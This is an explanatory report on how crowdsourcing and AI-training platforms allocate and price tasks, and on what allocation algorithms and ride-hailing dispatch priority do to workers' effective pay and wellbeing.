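# Algorithmic task allocation on crowdsourcing platforms and its effects on workers' pay and wellbeing

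## How crowdsourcing platforms give out work and pay for it

Crowdsourcing platforms are websites and apps through which organisations give small pieces of work to a large, scattered group of people. The work includes labelling images, transcribing recordings, answering academic surveys and, increasingly, writing and rating text that companies use to train AI models. A requester posts a task and pays a worker to do it, usually as an independent contractor with no guaranteed hours. The platform runs the marketplace, processes payments and sets most of the rules.

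A micro-task is a small online job paid by the piece. AI-training platforms, where people label, write or rate material for training and testing AI models, also offer longer jobs paid by the hour. In both cases, software called an allocation algorithm largely decides which of many thousands of workers gets which task. Allocation algorithms are one part of algorithmic management, the wider use of software to assign, price, monitor or rate work, or to discipline workers.

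Task allocation affects income because workers generally earn nothing while they search or wait for tasks. Two people with the same skills and the same rate per task can earn quite different amounts in a week if one is shown more work. Allocation also affects wellbeing, since workers who cannot tell when the next task will come cannot plan their day around it.

### One task from posting to payment

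On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that Amazon ran from 2005 until September 2026, a requester wrote a task, set a reward and chose which workers could see it. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, a worker then signed in, looked through a list of tasks they qualified for and clicked to accept one. This started a timer, and if it reached the limit the requester had set, the task went back on the list for someone else.

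Once the worker submitted an answer, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject it. Approval added the reward to the worker's balance, and the worker could choose to be paid every 3, 7, 14 or 30 days. Amazon held a new worker's rewards until the worker had been active for at least ten days.

A requester who thought an answer wrong or incomplete could reject it and pay nothing. Amazon took no part in that decision. A worker who disagreed could write to the requester, but some requesters did not check their messages every day. Amazon's rules gave the requester ownership of submitted work, with no exception for rejected answers.

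A rejection could also keep workers from getting later tasks, because requesters commonly screened them by approval rate, the share of past submissions that earlier requesters had accepted. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a study of people who answer surveys for money, admitted only workers with an approval rate above 98% and, on Mechanical Turk, at least 100 approved tasks. Three rejections were enough to put a worker with 100 approvals below 98%.

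### Four ways of giving out work

On an open list, workers search the posted tasks and take them first come, first served. Mechanical Turk worked mainly like this. In *How we're different from other platforms*, HumanSignal says thousands of workers on such marketplaces "race to grab tasks before they disappear". HumanSignal is a competitor with a different model to sell, but its description follows from the first-come rule. Workers who keep watching the list have a better chance of getting tasks, but they aren't paid for the time they spend watching.

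A platform with an open task list still has plenty of control, mainly through the eligibility filter, which determines who can see a task. Amazon used statistical models to score every worker on approval rates, length of time on the platform and variety of work. It gave the top scorers a "Masters" qualification, which opened tasks closed to everyone else. Workers could not apply for the status, and Amazon could withdraw it when their scores fell. Amazon also limited the number of tasks a person could do in a day to guard against automated answers.

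Under recommendation, software ranks or suggests tasks and the worker chooses among them. The ranking matters because few people will scroll to a listing far down the order, even if it is open to everyone in principle. On Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI-training projects, people looking for work can sort the listings by pay, date, popularity or "job fit", which Mercor bases on their profile.

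In dispatch, software offers or assigns a particular task to a particular worker, as ride-hailing apps do. The platform decides who hears of the job, when, and how long they have to answer. If several workers could do the same job, it may rank them by a priority score based on each worker's record. Some AI-training platforms use a slower version. Alignerr says in *How do I start working on a project after onboarding?* that it assigns projects according to availability and interview performance. The worker gets a message with the project's details and pay rate, and may accept or decline.

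The remaining arrangement resembles hiring. A worker applies or fills in a profile, and an algorithm scores their résumé, an interview or a test before anyone offers them work. The platform exercises its power at this stage by choosing the test and setting the passing score, and workers who fail may never learn why.

Under all four arrangements, workers' earnings also depend on how tasks are priced and whether accounts are suspended. On Mechanical Turk, the requester set the price. Other platforms may use individually set pay, where the platform calculates an offer for each task, and possibly for each worker, instead of publishing a rate. A suspended worker gets no tasks at all. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Krystal Kauffman (2026) recalls that faulty algorithms caused account suspensions, and that security checks could ban people for sharing an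 internet address with a relative in the same house. Kauffman worked on the platform and heard many complaints as an organiser with Turkopticon, a worker-run advocacy group, but the account doesn't include a count of how often such suspensions happened.

Few platforms fit a single type. A worker may have to pass a test to join a project, wait for a notification that it has tasks, and then race other workers to claim them.

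### Effective hourly pay

Suppose a task pays $0.50 and takes four minutes. A worker who did nothing else would finish fifteen an hour and earn $7.50, and requesters who consider hourly pay probably have that figure in mind. But if finding each task takes another two minutes, the worker finishes only ten an hour and earns $5.00. If requesters also reject one task in ten, the worker is paid for nine and earns $4.50.

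That last figure is effective hourly pay: money received divided by all the hours given to the platform. Write *p* for the reward, *t* for the minutes of work per task, *s* for the minutes of searching per task and *r* for the share of tasks that requesters reject. Then

effective hourly pay = 60 × *p* × (1 − *r*) / (*t* + *s*).

The gap between $7.50 and $4.50 comes entirely from unpaid time, which the worker spends searching, waiting, qualifying, and doing work that they never submit or a requester rejects. Utilisation is the share of a worker's time on the platform that goes to paid tasks. In the example, nine paid tasks of four minutes each fill 36 minutes of the hour, so utilisation is 60% and the worker earns 60% of $7.50, or $4.50. An allocation algorithm can therefore raise or lower a worker's earnings without any change in price, just by changing how long the worker looks for the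 next task.

The numbers in the example are invented, but researchers have measured the real ones by logging workers' activity. The example also leaves out the time a worker spends on tests and training before the first task, which increases with the skill the job requires.

### Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2005 to 2026

Amazon first built Mechanical Turk to help label data for its own store and launched it as a marketplace in 2005. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human chess master hidden inside, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the product "artificial artificial intelligence". Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries. The Next Web notes in *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) that this count was not recent and that Amazon has not disclosed how many workers were still active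 at the end.

For some workers, the platform was a main source of income. Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, started in 2008 while on maternity leave and went full time in 2012 after losing a job. Kauffman started in 2015, when an illness made it necessary to work from home. Pawloski told CNBC that the platform had been declining for years as Amazon put less into it and workers moved to new rivals.

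In Mechanical Turk's last years, many of its workers were passing tasks to AI models. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) reran a task from earlier research on the platform, in which workers summarise abstracts. They recorded keystrokes, used a classifier to detect machine-written text, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. The Next Web reported that up to 46% of the platform's workers were using AI for their tasks, but the study can't support that claim because it covered only one task, which was unusually well suited to a chatbot. Veselovsky and colleagues said it was unclear how far the result extends to other tasks.

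Later evidence points to heavier use of language models. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 49 people on Mechanical Turk and 50 on Prolific, a rival platform popular with academics. They logged typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. This behaviour suggested that over 80% of the Mechanical Turk respondents had used a language model for at least one written answer, against under 10% on Prolific. The samples are small, and the researchers could not independently confirm who had used AI, or distinguish people who had a chatbot tidy their grammar from people who had it write the whole answer. Still, the gap between the platforms is too wide to put down to chance. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for a further group on Mechanical Turk, AI use fell but data quality got worse.

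Piece pay gives workers a reason to use chatbots. If a chatbot cut the work in the example above from four minutes to two, effective pay would rise from $4.50 an hour to $6.75, with one task in ten rejected. The gain would disappear if requesters rejected four tasks in ten, though a worker with that record would soon fail most approval-rate filters. Written answers that researchers collected on Mechanical Turk in its final years, including answers about pay and stress, may therefore not all be the workers' own words.

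Amazon stopped accepting new customers on the platform on 30 July 2026. News of the full closure broke on 25 August. A notice on the site said, "Following an assessment, we've made the decision to close", and Amazon has given no other reason. According to Kauffman, only a fraction of workers saw the notice, and most of those Kauffman encountered heard about the closure from one another before Amazon's bulk email arrived on 27 August. The platform closed permanently on 30 September.

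Work still awaiting a decision on that day fell under the usual 30-day rule. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject it, and any work they had not decided on by then counted as approved. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk's workers from two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, which companies had used for data labelling and human review.

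### Where the work is now

Much of the demand for human data has moved from Mechanical Turk to companies that recruit and vet people for AI developers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), a feature on the better-paid end of this market, names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as the middlemen, with OpenAI and Meta among their customers. These middlemen publish help pages for workers, which are the best public record of how they give out work. But the companies write the pages themselves, and outsiders cannot check most of the claims in them.

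**Prolific** works much like an open list. Researchers set filters such as age or country, and eligible people take places first come, first served. Prolific tells participants in *How are studies distributed?* that it spreads studies evenly, and that someone who has completed many recently may temporarily get fewer invitations. It tells researchers in *How do I choose who takes my study?* that "allocation algorithms" share out places fairly, but that the system may prioritise filling the study fast when several filters shrink the pool. These aims can conflict, because the people who fill a study fastest are presumably those who are always online, and an even spread would hold them back. Prolific does not publish how it balances the two aims, how many studies count as "many", or how long the reduction in invitations lasts.

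It is unclear what Prolific's algorithm rations. According to Prolific's *How do participants find out about my study?*, every eligible person can see a study on their dashboard while logged in. Prolific also emails invitations to a random subset of eligible people, and sends more every 48 hours while places remain. If both statements hold, the random emails give everyone a chance at studies that fill slowly, while studies that fill quickly go to whoever has the dashboard open. Prolific does not guarantee studies every day. It sets a minimum hourly rate, which the Gureckis Lab, a university research group, gives as $8 in its guide to running experiments. The minimum covers only the time a study takes, so a participant who spends half an hour watching for a half-hour study can earn just $4 for the hour.

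Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI, pays people to write prompts, rank AI outputs and improve answers. Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025) reports that Outlier has hundreds of thousands of contributors. Outlier's *Frequently asked questions* estimates that joining takes 30 to 90 minutes of forms, identity checks and skill screenings, and each project then adds its own onboarding. Contributors start earning only with the tasks that follow. Someone who spent 90 minutes qualifying for a project that paid $30 an hour, and then got six hours of work from it, would average $24 an hour once the qualifying time is counted.

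Outlier uses software to match contributors to projects. During 2025 it extended a second route, a Marketplace where people browse open projects themselves, and Outlier (2025) described the two as running side by side. Outlier announced in *Your expertise, your choice* (2026) that most contributors had access to the Marketplace by January 2026. The Marketplace is personalised and lists projects that fit a person's verified skills, so it recommends only projects the person is eligible for.

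Workers assigned to a project are not guaranteed any tasks. According to Outlier's *How can I get assigned to more projects?*, which survives as a copy on a third-party help-desk address and may be out of date, all eligible workers hear about new tasks at the same time, and the notification doesn't reserve any for them. The software therefore chooses who is eligible, and the fastest of those workers get the tasks. Some projects also cap how much one person can do in a given period. Outlier acknowledges that it occasionally has more qualified people than active tasks, but workers' own accounts of empty queues are much harsher.

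Outlier sets pay task by task. Within one project, the rate can differ between tasks and over time, and contributors see it before they accept. Outlier gives a range of $10 to $50 an hour. It says that rates attach to tasks and not to a person's account, but it also lists expertise and location among the factors that affect them. It does not publish its method for setting rates. According to Outlier's *Why have my projects been disabled or removed?*, another third-party copy, the company also will not explain to a contributor why they lost access to a particular project. It lists common causes instead, including finished projects, automatically scored assessments and drops in accuracy.

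**Mercor** comes closest to hiring by algorithm. Applicants talk for about 20 minutes to an AI interviewer, which transcribes and evaluates their answers. Mercor calls this the "standard and only method for screening candidates" in *AI Interview*. Applicants may retake an interview up to three times, but hiring managers can see how many times they did, and the company does not release recordings or transcripts to applicants.

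When someone passes an assessment that Mercor recommended to them, the company automatically considers them for new roles that use it, and they do not need to apply. Mercor may score and weight the same assessment differently for different roles, and its support staff do not give out scores. The company forbids using AI tools to write answers unless it explicitly allows them, and it blocks copying and pasting in some tests.

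Workers can receive an offer for a listing they have never seen. Mercor marks people as "prequalified" based on match scores, availability and completed requirements, or because a member of a hiring team found their profile. A project team can then send them an "instant offer" with an expiry date. Mercor says it bases the match on work history, past interviews and assessments, and listed skills, but it does not give their weights. People send the offers, so the algorithm does not strictly make the final decision, but Mercor does not indicate how often teams pass over its ranking. The company makes its money from a margin on what the client pays, but does not give the size of that margin where it describes it.

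The other platforms differ less in how they allocate work. CrowdGen, the contributor platform of the data company Appen, shows people only the projects for which their location, language, qualifications or demographic group make them eligible. According to its *Project allocation criteria*, CrowdGen considers past performance only in exceptional cases, mainly for specialist work such as translation or law. Handshake AI says in *Project Participation* that its projects are "not self-serve" and that it matches workers to them by qualifications, experience and profile. HumanSignal accepts a worker onto a project, trains them and then assigns them a queue of tasks, which should reduce the time they spend searching for work as long as the queue contains tasks.

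Outlier, Mercor and CrowdGen all tell workers that turning down or ignoring a project will not reduce the work they are offered later. If this is true, their algorithms differ from dispatch systems that factor acceptance into a worker's priority score. Workers cannot check this, because a quiet month after a refusal looks the same whether the software penalised them or clients had less work.

*The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' running tally of platforms' own listings, included 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Workers earn these rates only for the hours of work they get.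 The help pages of Prolific, Outlier and Mercor give no figure for how many eligible people compete for a typical task or how much of their time workers spend without one. Nobody can convert an advertised rate into effective hourly pay without those figures.

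## How recommendation and assignment algorithms match workers to tasks

Computer scientists have published many algorithms for matching workers to tasks, but platforms such as Outlier and Mercor do not publish theirs. The papers describe what information about workers the common methods require and what each method maximises, which is rarely the worker's pay. They do not show which method a particular platform uses today.

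### Recommending tasks from past behaviour

Content-based recommendation software records features of each task, such as its category, pay and length, and builds a profile of each worker from the tasks they have completed. It then scores open tasks by how well they fit the profile and lists the highest-scoring tasks first, so a worker who has transcribed forty receipts will see more receipt transcription tasks.

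Collaborative filtering recommends tasks by comparing workers, and can work without task descriptions. Suppose Ana and Ben have both transcribed receipts and tagged audio clips, and Ben has also written product descriptions. Because their histories are similar, the software suggests product descriptions to Ana. Online shops recommend films and books in the same way. The method can introduce workers to kinds of tasks they have never tried, which is unlikely when recommendations are based only on a worker's own history.

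Both methods work badly for newcomers, who have no history to compare. A platform can collect the missing information with a questionnaire or a skills test, or it can rank newcomers low. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) describes a freelance marketplace whose software ranks applicants mostly by their reputation and past performance on the site and does not use their bids or proposals.

New tasks cause a similar problem. *Efficient Learning-Based Recommendation Algorithms for Top-N Tasks and Top-N Workers* (2018) points out that crowdsourcing systems handle a huge flow of short-lived tasks, so a batch may be finished before the software has data from enough workers. The paper's method therefore also scores how well each worker suits a category of tasks.

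Tasks also run out, whereas a shop can sell the same film to everyone who sees it recommended. If software puts one well-paid batch of 50 tasks at the top of 1,000 workers' lists, at least 950 of them will get none of the tasks. A recommender that scores tasks separately for each worker doesn't account for how many others are shown the same batch.

### Pushing tasks to chosen workers

On an open list, the first person to click gets the task, even if someone better suited is about to log in. *Pick-A-Crowd* (Difallah, Demartini and Cudré-Mauroux, 2013) describes a system that instead ranked the available workers for each task and sent it to the top few. Researchers call this "push" allocation, as opposed to the "pull" of an open list.

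The team wanted to rank people before they had done any work, so it used their Facebook activity. More than 170 people, whom the researchers recruited through Mechanical Turk, installed an app that read which pages they had liked. The researchers then tried several ways of turning likes into a ranking:

- The requester chose Facebook categories, such as "Athlete", and the software ranked workers by how many pages they liked in those categories.
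- The software used the task's description or its possible answers as a search query over the liked pages. Each page it found counted as a vote for the workers who liked it.
- The software linked pages and possible answers to a public database of facts and looked for connections. Someone who liked Tom Hanks and Julia Roberts would rank high for recognising Meg Ryan, another actor.

The test had 320 questions about actors, footballers, musicians, authors, films, anime and cricket. The majority answer of the first three workers to arrive on Mechanical Turk was correct 66% of the time. The best push method, which used voting based on the task description and five workers per question, reached 85% accuracy, a relative improvement of 29%.

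Much of that improvement came from cricket, where the first arrivals got almost nothing right and the voting method scored 72%. Without cricket, the first arrivals average 77% and the voting method 87%, so the relative improvement shrinks to 13%. On anime, the first arrivals beat every push method. The questions also suited the approach, because liking cricket pages is a fair sign of knowing about cricket, while few Facebook likes would show who transcribes receipts carefully.

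Difallah and colleagues measured accuracy and did not report earnings, but their results suggest that the ranking would cause some highly accurate workers to lose work. These workers had liked few relevant pages, so they would have ranked too low to be offered the task, whereas they could at least have seen it on an open list.

The system's design also included pay formulas, which the researchers did not test. One formula, an early proposal for individually set pay, divided the requester's budget in proportion to how well each worker matched each task, so two people could receive different amounts for the same work.

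### Assignment as an optimisation problem

Ranking workers separately for each task can put the same person at the top every time. An assignment algorithm considers all the tasks and workers together. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the chance that worker *i* does task *j* correctly, and let *x*ᵢⱼ equal 1 if the worker gets the task and 0 otherwise. The software chooses the *x* values to

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ,

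where each task goes to at most one worker and each worker gets at most one task per round. Mathematicians solved this problem decades ago, and a computer can find the best assignment quickly even for large numbers of workers.

This is the requester's goal. The sum counts correct answers but includes neither the price of a task nor a worker's income. A platform has reason to adopt the same goal, since satisfied requesters come back.

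Suppose each round brings one labelling task that pays $1 and one transcription task that pays $3. Two workers are available, with these chances of doing each task correctly:

| | Labelling ($1) | Transcription ($3) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Worker B | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If A transcribes and B labels, the requester can expect 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 correct tasks. If they swap tasks, the requester can expect 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. The software therefore always gives A the transcription. If the requester pays only for correct work, A can expect to earn 0.8 × $3 = $2.40 a round and B 0.8 × $1 = $0.80, or $24 and $8 over ten rounds.

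Workers A and B both succeed at 80% of the tasks they get, but A earns three times as much because transcription pays three times as much. Each round's sum is separate, so B's low earnings in the first nine rounds have no effect on the tenth. Some researchers add fairness constraints so that past earnings affect later rounds.

B could also change the outcome by getting better at transcription. The software would swap the two workers' tasks once B's chance of success at transcription passed 0.7, because 0.9 + 0.7 equals the 1.6 correct tasks expected from the current assignment. But B never gets a transcription task to practise on, and the software gets no new evidence of how well B can transcribe.

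### Learning skills while assigning work

A real requester does not start with a table of success rates. Ho and Vaughan (2012), in *Online Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing Markets*, designed an algorithm that estimates them as it goes. The requester has several kinds of task and needs each done a fixed number of times. Workers arrive one by one, and each must get a task on arrival. The algorithm then works as follows:

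1. For an initial share of arrivals, such as the first 10%, it gives each worker whichever kind of task that person has done least often, and records the result.
2. It averages the results to estimate each worker's skill at each kind of task. It also calculates a baseline for each kind, which represents what the requester gives up by using one of its remaining places.
3. For all later arrivals, it subtracts the baseline from the worker's estimated skill and assigns the kind of task with the largest difference, as long as places remain.

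The baseline matters when an easy task is in short supply. In the two-worker example, suppose the baseline is 0.2 for labelling and zero for transcription. A then scores 0.7 for labelling and 0.8 for transcription, while B scores 0.6 and 0.5, so A gets the transcription and B the labelling, whoever arrives first. A "greedy" algorithm gives each arriving worker the task they do best. If A arrived first, it would assign A the labelling and leave B with the transcription.

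Ho and Vaughan proved that the method comes close to the best possible result if workers return often enough. Under their conditions, the requester very probably gets at least (1 − *γ*)(1 − 2*ε*) of the value it would get if it knew every worker's skills perfectly, where *γ* is the share of arrivals used for exploring and *ε* bounds the average error in the skill estimates. If both are 0.1, the guaranteed share is 72%.

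The researchers tested the method on Mechanical Turk, where workers sorted pictures of ellipses into two groups. Different workers saw different sample pictures, which trained them to notice length, colour or angle. Each job contained eight tasks of sixteen pictures and paid five cents, with bonuses for completing at least 25 or 50 jobs. In total, 612 workers completed 8,000 jobs. Because everyone did all eight tasks, the researchers could replay the records under different assignment rules and compare the results.

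When the tasks ranged from easy to hard, greedy rules did better at first. They then used up the easy tasks and had to give hard ones to people who could not do them, so Ho and Vaughan's method finished ahead. When each worker had a single speciality, its lead over the greedy rules was small. Success was measured by the share of pictures sorted correctly. Pay did not depend on which tasks the software would have assigned, so the test cannot show how the method affects earnings.

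An algorithm may have little data on many workers. In the records, 268 of the 612 people completed only one job, while 53 regulars did more than half of all the work. An algorithm can estimate the regulars' skills well, but its estimate for a first-time worker is close to a guess.

Bad luck during the exploring phase can also have lasting effects. Suppose B's real chance of success at transcription were 0.75, high enough to deserve the better-paid task. If the software tested B on four transcriptions, B would have a 26% chance of getting two or fewer right. The software would then estimate B's skill at 0.5 or lower and assign B labelling from then on.

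In *Online Assignment of Heterogeneous Tasks in Crowdsourcing Markets*, Assadi, Hsu and Jabbari (2015) included pay by having workers state their price for each task. They too took the requester's point of view, aiming to assign as many tasks as possible within a fixed budget, which favours workers who ask for less. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) adds a long-run limit on how much each person or AI model can take on. This limit would stop one strong worker from receiving every task, but it is meant to respect capacity, not to share out income.

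### Simulating the effect on earnings

Borchert, Hirth and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Task Recommendation Systems in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, noted that earlier evaluations had covered recommendation accuracy or work quality. They knew of no study of how task recommendation affected crowd workers, so they built a simulation to measure workers' success rates and hourly earnings.

In one model, tasks arrive in batches of 30 to 500 identical items. Each batch belongs to a category and has a fixed price, between $0.10 and $1.50 per task, and a fixed completion time of a few minutes to an hour. Specialist workers are very good at one category, while the rest, called "average" workers, are fairly good at two or more. All workers do poorly outside their preferred categories.

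The simulation picks an idle worker at random and recommends a task. If the task does not suit the worker's skills, there is a 50% chance that the worker looks for a suitable one and takes the recommended task only if there is none. Workers receive the full price if they succeed and nothing if they fail, and failed tasks go back into the pool.

The recommendation rule is content-based. Each worker first completes training tasks in every category. The software then picks at random among the categories that have open tasks and in which the worker has succeeded more than half the time. If there are none, it uses the worker's best category. In that category, it recommends the task that pays the most per minute. The comparison rule picks any available task at random.

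Borchert and colleagues first varied six settings to see which ones raised success rates and earnings. They then put all the favourable settings into one imaginary platform, which they called specialised, and all the unfavourable ones into another, which they called unspecialised:

| Setting | Specialised platform | Unspecialised platform |
|---|---|---|
| Task categories | 4 | 20 |
| Share of workers who are specialists | 10% | 90% |
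| Specialists' success rate in their category | 90% | 75% |
| Average workers' success rate in preferred categories | 70% | 55% |
| Workers | 10 | 100 |
| Average time between new batches | 4.3 minutes | 12.4 minutes |

They ran both rules on the same workers and tasks for six simulated hours. Compared with random selection, the recommender had these effects:

| Change for the worker | Specialised platform | Unspecialised platform |
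|---|---|---|
| Success rate and earnings both rose | 74.5% | 54.4% |
| Only earnings rose | 23.5% | 19.2% |
| Only success rate rose | 1.3% | 8.6% |
| Success rate and earnings both fell | 0.7% | 17.8% |

Most workers on both platforms therefore gained. The researchers highlighted the 17.8% on the unspecialised platform who lost on both measures, and described these losses as slight. In total, earnings fell for about 26% of workers on that platform and 2% on the specialised one.

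The amount of work available probably explains more of the difference between the platforms than specialisation does. The specialised platform has about 29 times as many new batches per worker. When work is that plentiful, a good match for one worker takes little away from the others, but when it is scarce, whoever gets the recommendation first takes the best-paid task in a category and the others must take what remains.

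Part of the gain probably comes from selecting better-paid tasks rather than from matching skills. The recommender chooses the best-paid task in a category, while the random rule ignores pay. This would explain why some workers earned more even though their success rate fell slightly. Real workers on an open list also look for good pay, so random selection is a poor approximation of what they would do unaided. However, choosing a task takes no time in the simulation, so the results leave out any increase in effective hourly pay that a real recommender could bring by shortening searches.

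The model also holds the number of workers and the price of each task fixed. On a real platform with free entry, higher earnings could attract new workers, who would compete for the same tasks and make everyone wait longer. Requesters who received more correct work might post more tasks, which would help workers, or find that they could pay less for the same quality. The simulation leaves out these responses and covers only six hours, so it cannot show which effect would be larger. Its result suggests what a recommender might do in its first day, before anyone has reacted to it.

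### What newer algorithms maximise

Recent designs are more elaborate, but most still pursue the goals of requesters or platforms. *Adaptive Two-Sided Assortment Optimization* (2025) maximises revenue by choosing which jobs to show freelancers, and uses job postings from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Samanta et al. (2025), in *Enhancing Crowdsourcing Through Skill and Willingness-aligned Task Assignment with Workforce Composition Balance*, maximise net utility within task budgets. They account for workers' willingness to do a task and give workers a satisfaction score, which helps the platform retain skilled people.

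*Sustainable Multi-Agent Crowdsourcing via Physics-Informed Bandits* (Banerjee, 2026) accounts for tiredness in assigning tasks. It simulates 100 workers who tire with each task and recover somewhat in each round without one. Past a "burnout" threshold, a worker's chance of success falls to a tenth of its normal level. Rules that always chose the apparent best worker concentrated the work on as few as six workers and assigned 12% to 14% of tasks to someone past the threshold.

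Banerjee's own method maximises successful tasks while steering work away from tired workers. Over 200 tasks, it used only 7.6% of the workforce, so about 92 of the 100 workers got no tasks. Banerjee counts this as a strength, because keeping every worker engaged costs a platform money. Other learning methods spread the work across all 100 workers and almost eliminated burnout. The study reports success, fatigue and the number of workers used, but not what workers earned. Its "burnout" is a number in a formula, which is weak evidence about the wellbeing of real people.

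Some platforms run contests in which many people do the work and only the winner gets the prize. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for recommending contests to workers that aims for high total effort for the platform and low "regret" for workers. Regret is how much better off a worker would have been in a different contest, given what everyone else chose. In 1,000 synthetic test cases, the method usually did well on both.

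Workers can have low regret and still be poorly paid. In the simplest version of the model, a worker's chance of winning equals that worker's share of the total effort. With a $100 prize and two equal contestants, each puts in effort worth $25 and can expect to win $50, a net gain of $25. With ten contestants, each puts in $9 of effort for an expected $10, a net gain of $1. Total effort rises from $50 to $90, which counts as an improvement for the platform, while the workers' combined gain falls from $50 to $10. The workers still have no regret if every other contest is just as crowded, because switching would not increase their expected gain.

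In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) try to help more workers find a job, a goal closer to workers' interests. They studied Timee, a Japanese app for one-off shifts in restaurants, shops and warehouses. Workers save listings they like and receive a notification when a shift comes up. Shifts are first come, first served. Timee's existing recommender shows each person the 16 listings they are most likely to save. This steers people towards popular listings, some of which offer few shifts.

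The new recommender gives more exposure to listings that have recently posted shifts or failed to fill them. In simulations based on Timee's data, it raised the share of active job seekers who found a shift in each round from 57.6% to 70.0%. Timee then made it the default in Aomori prefecture for a month in early 2026 and used Iwate as the comparison. Matches increased, but there was no detectable change in the share of places filled at active listings. Because the test compared only two prefectures, a local event in either could have affected the result.

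Sekiya and colleagues list matches, saved listings and exposure among the trial's outcomes, but not workers' earnings. Timee takes a 30% commission on completed matches, so it profits when more shifts are filled, whoever fills them. Its shifts are longer than micro-tasks and take place in person, so the size of the effect may be different on micro-task platforms. The crowding problem probably occurs there too, because Outlier also notifies many eligible workers at once and lets the fastest take the tasks.

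Recommenders for ordinary job search typically maximise clicks, applications or hires. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) propose maximising the job seeker's welfare instead. Their method combines how much a person would benefit from a job with the chance that an application succeeds, and field experiments helped them estimate both. They found substantial welfare gains by their own measure. A version for micro-tasks could multiply the reward by the chance of getting the task and having it approved, then divide by the minutes it takes.

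A growing number of algorithms decide whether a person gets the task at all. *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (2026) splits labelling work into parts and assigns each to an AI model, a crowd worker or an expert to get the best quality within a budget. *JABER* (2026) chooses which check to run next on an existing label, aiming to minimise the expected loss from errors and checking. In budgets like these, workers' pay is a cost to control.

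*CrowdAgent* (2025) lets AI models label what they can and sends the items that remain uncertain to people on a crowdsourcing platform. In its main tests, people labelled only 5% or 15% of the items. These items are likely to be harder and so take longer. In the earlier example of a $0.50 task, doubling the working time from four minutes to eight at the same price would cut effective hourly pay from $4.50 to $2.70.

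## Platform records: what priority in dispatch does to earnings

In simulations such as Borchert and colleagues', researchers have to assume how workers respond to an allocation rule. Once a company puts a rule into use, its transaction records show who got the work, how long they waited and what they earned. The most detailed records come from ride-hailing and delivery, where apps log the time and place of every job. Some of the findings depend on features of driving that online work lacks.

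### A thirty-day score for drivers

Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024), in *Driving the Drivers*, studied a leading Asian ride-hailing company, anonymized as Platform X. The transport authority of a city of about 11 million people gave them records of every completed ride-hailing trip from December 2018. Platform X had more than 90% of the city's ride-hailing market. The analysis covers 40,104 of its drivers over the month's 21 working days.

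Platform X usually sends a booking to drivers within three kilometres of the rider and gives preference to those with higher priority scores. Drivers earn points for the time they spend carrying riders, with more points per hour at certain times of day. The score is the sum of the last thirty days' points, so a driver who works steadily and then takes two weeks off loses nearly half of it. The app shows drivers the points formula, their current score and how they compare with others in the city.

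Chen and colleagues did not have the scores, so they sorted drivers by schedule. Interviews with drivers and engineers indicated that midday and night work earned extra points, so the researchers counted drivers as favoured if they worked at least two hours in a row in those periods on eight or more days. About 59% of drivers qualified. The paper calls them "high-performing", but the label is based on when they worked, not how well they drove.

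| Average | Favoured drivers | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked in the month | 159 | 26 |
| Trips per hour | 1.90 | 1.76 |
| Minutes per hour carrying riders | 30.7 | 29.3 |
| Minutes per hour waiting for a booking | 18.6 | 20.4 |
| Earnings per hour (in CCY, the paper's label for the local currency) | 50.4 | 46.5 |

All drivers work under the same fare schedule and receive about 79% of what the rider pays, but among drivers working in the same hour and districts, those favoured in dispatch earned about 8% more per hour. They got 7.1% more trips, spent 10.5% less time waiting, and had slightly fewer cancellations by riders. Priority raises hourly pay mainly by increasing the time drivers spend carrying riders, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the pay gap.

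When drivers worked mattered more for their hourly pay than how many hours they worked. Chen and colleagues found that hourly pay differed by less than 1% between drivers at the 25th and 75th percentiles of monthly hours (27 and 172 hours). It differed by 6.4% between drivers at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the share of time spent in periods that earned extra points (55% and 72%).

Economists call this a flexibility penalty, meaning that people who need to choose their own hours earn less per hour. Gig work is supposed to avoid it, because each job pays the same whoever does it. A typical driver outside the favoured group worked 26 hours a month and lost about 100 CCY, or two hours' earnings. Someone who drove 159 hours a month at the wrong times of day would lose around 600 CCY.

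### Does the score cause the gap?

Platform X does not hand out scores at random, so favoured drivers might earn more for other reasons. Chen and colleagues tested several:

- **Better locations.** They compared drivers in the same square kilometre and the same quarter of an hour, and the gap barely changed.
- **Choosing trips.** Favoured drivers cancelled fewer bookings than the others, so they were not earning more by dropping bad trips.
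- **Speed.** Favoured drivers drove 0.5% faster, which would bring in at most 0.24 CCY an hour.

The location test used only drivers who had also been active in the previous hour. Before the finer location controls were added, the gap in this smaller sample was 2.7 CCY an hour, or about 6%. People who work short shifts have more first hours, when they may start part-way through or wait for a first booking, so some of the 8% may come from that and not from the score.

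Another problem is that the researchers classified drivers by their December schedules and measured their pay in the same month. A driver who earned well in the first week might have worked more because of it, and so ended up in the favoured group.

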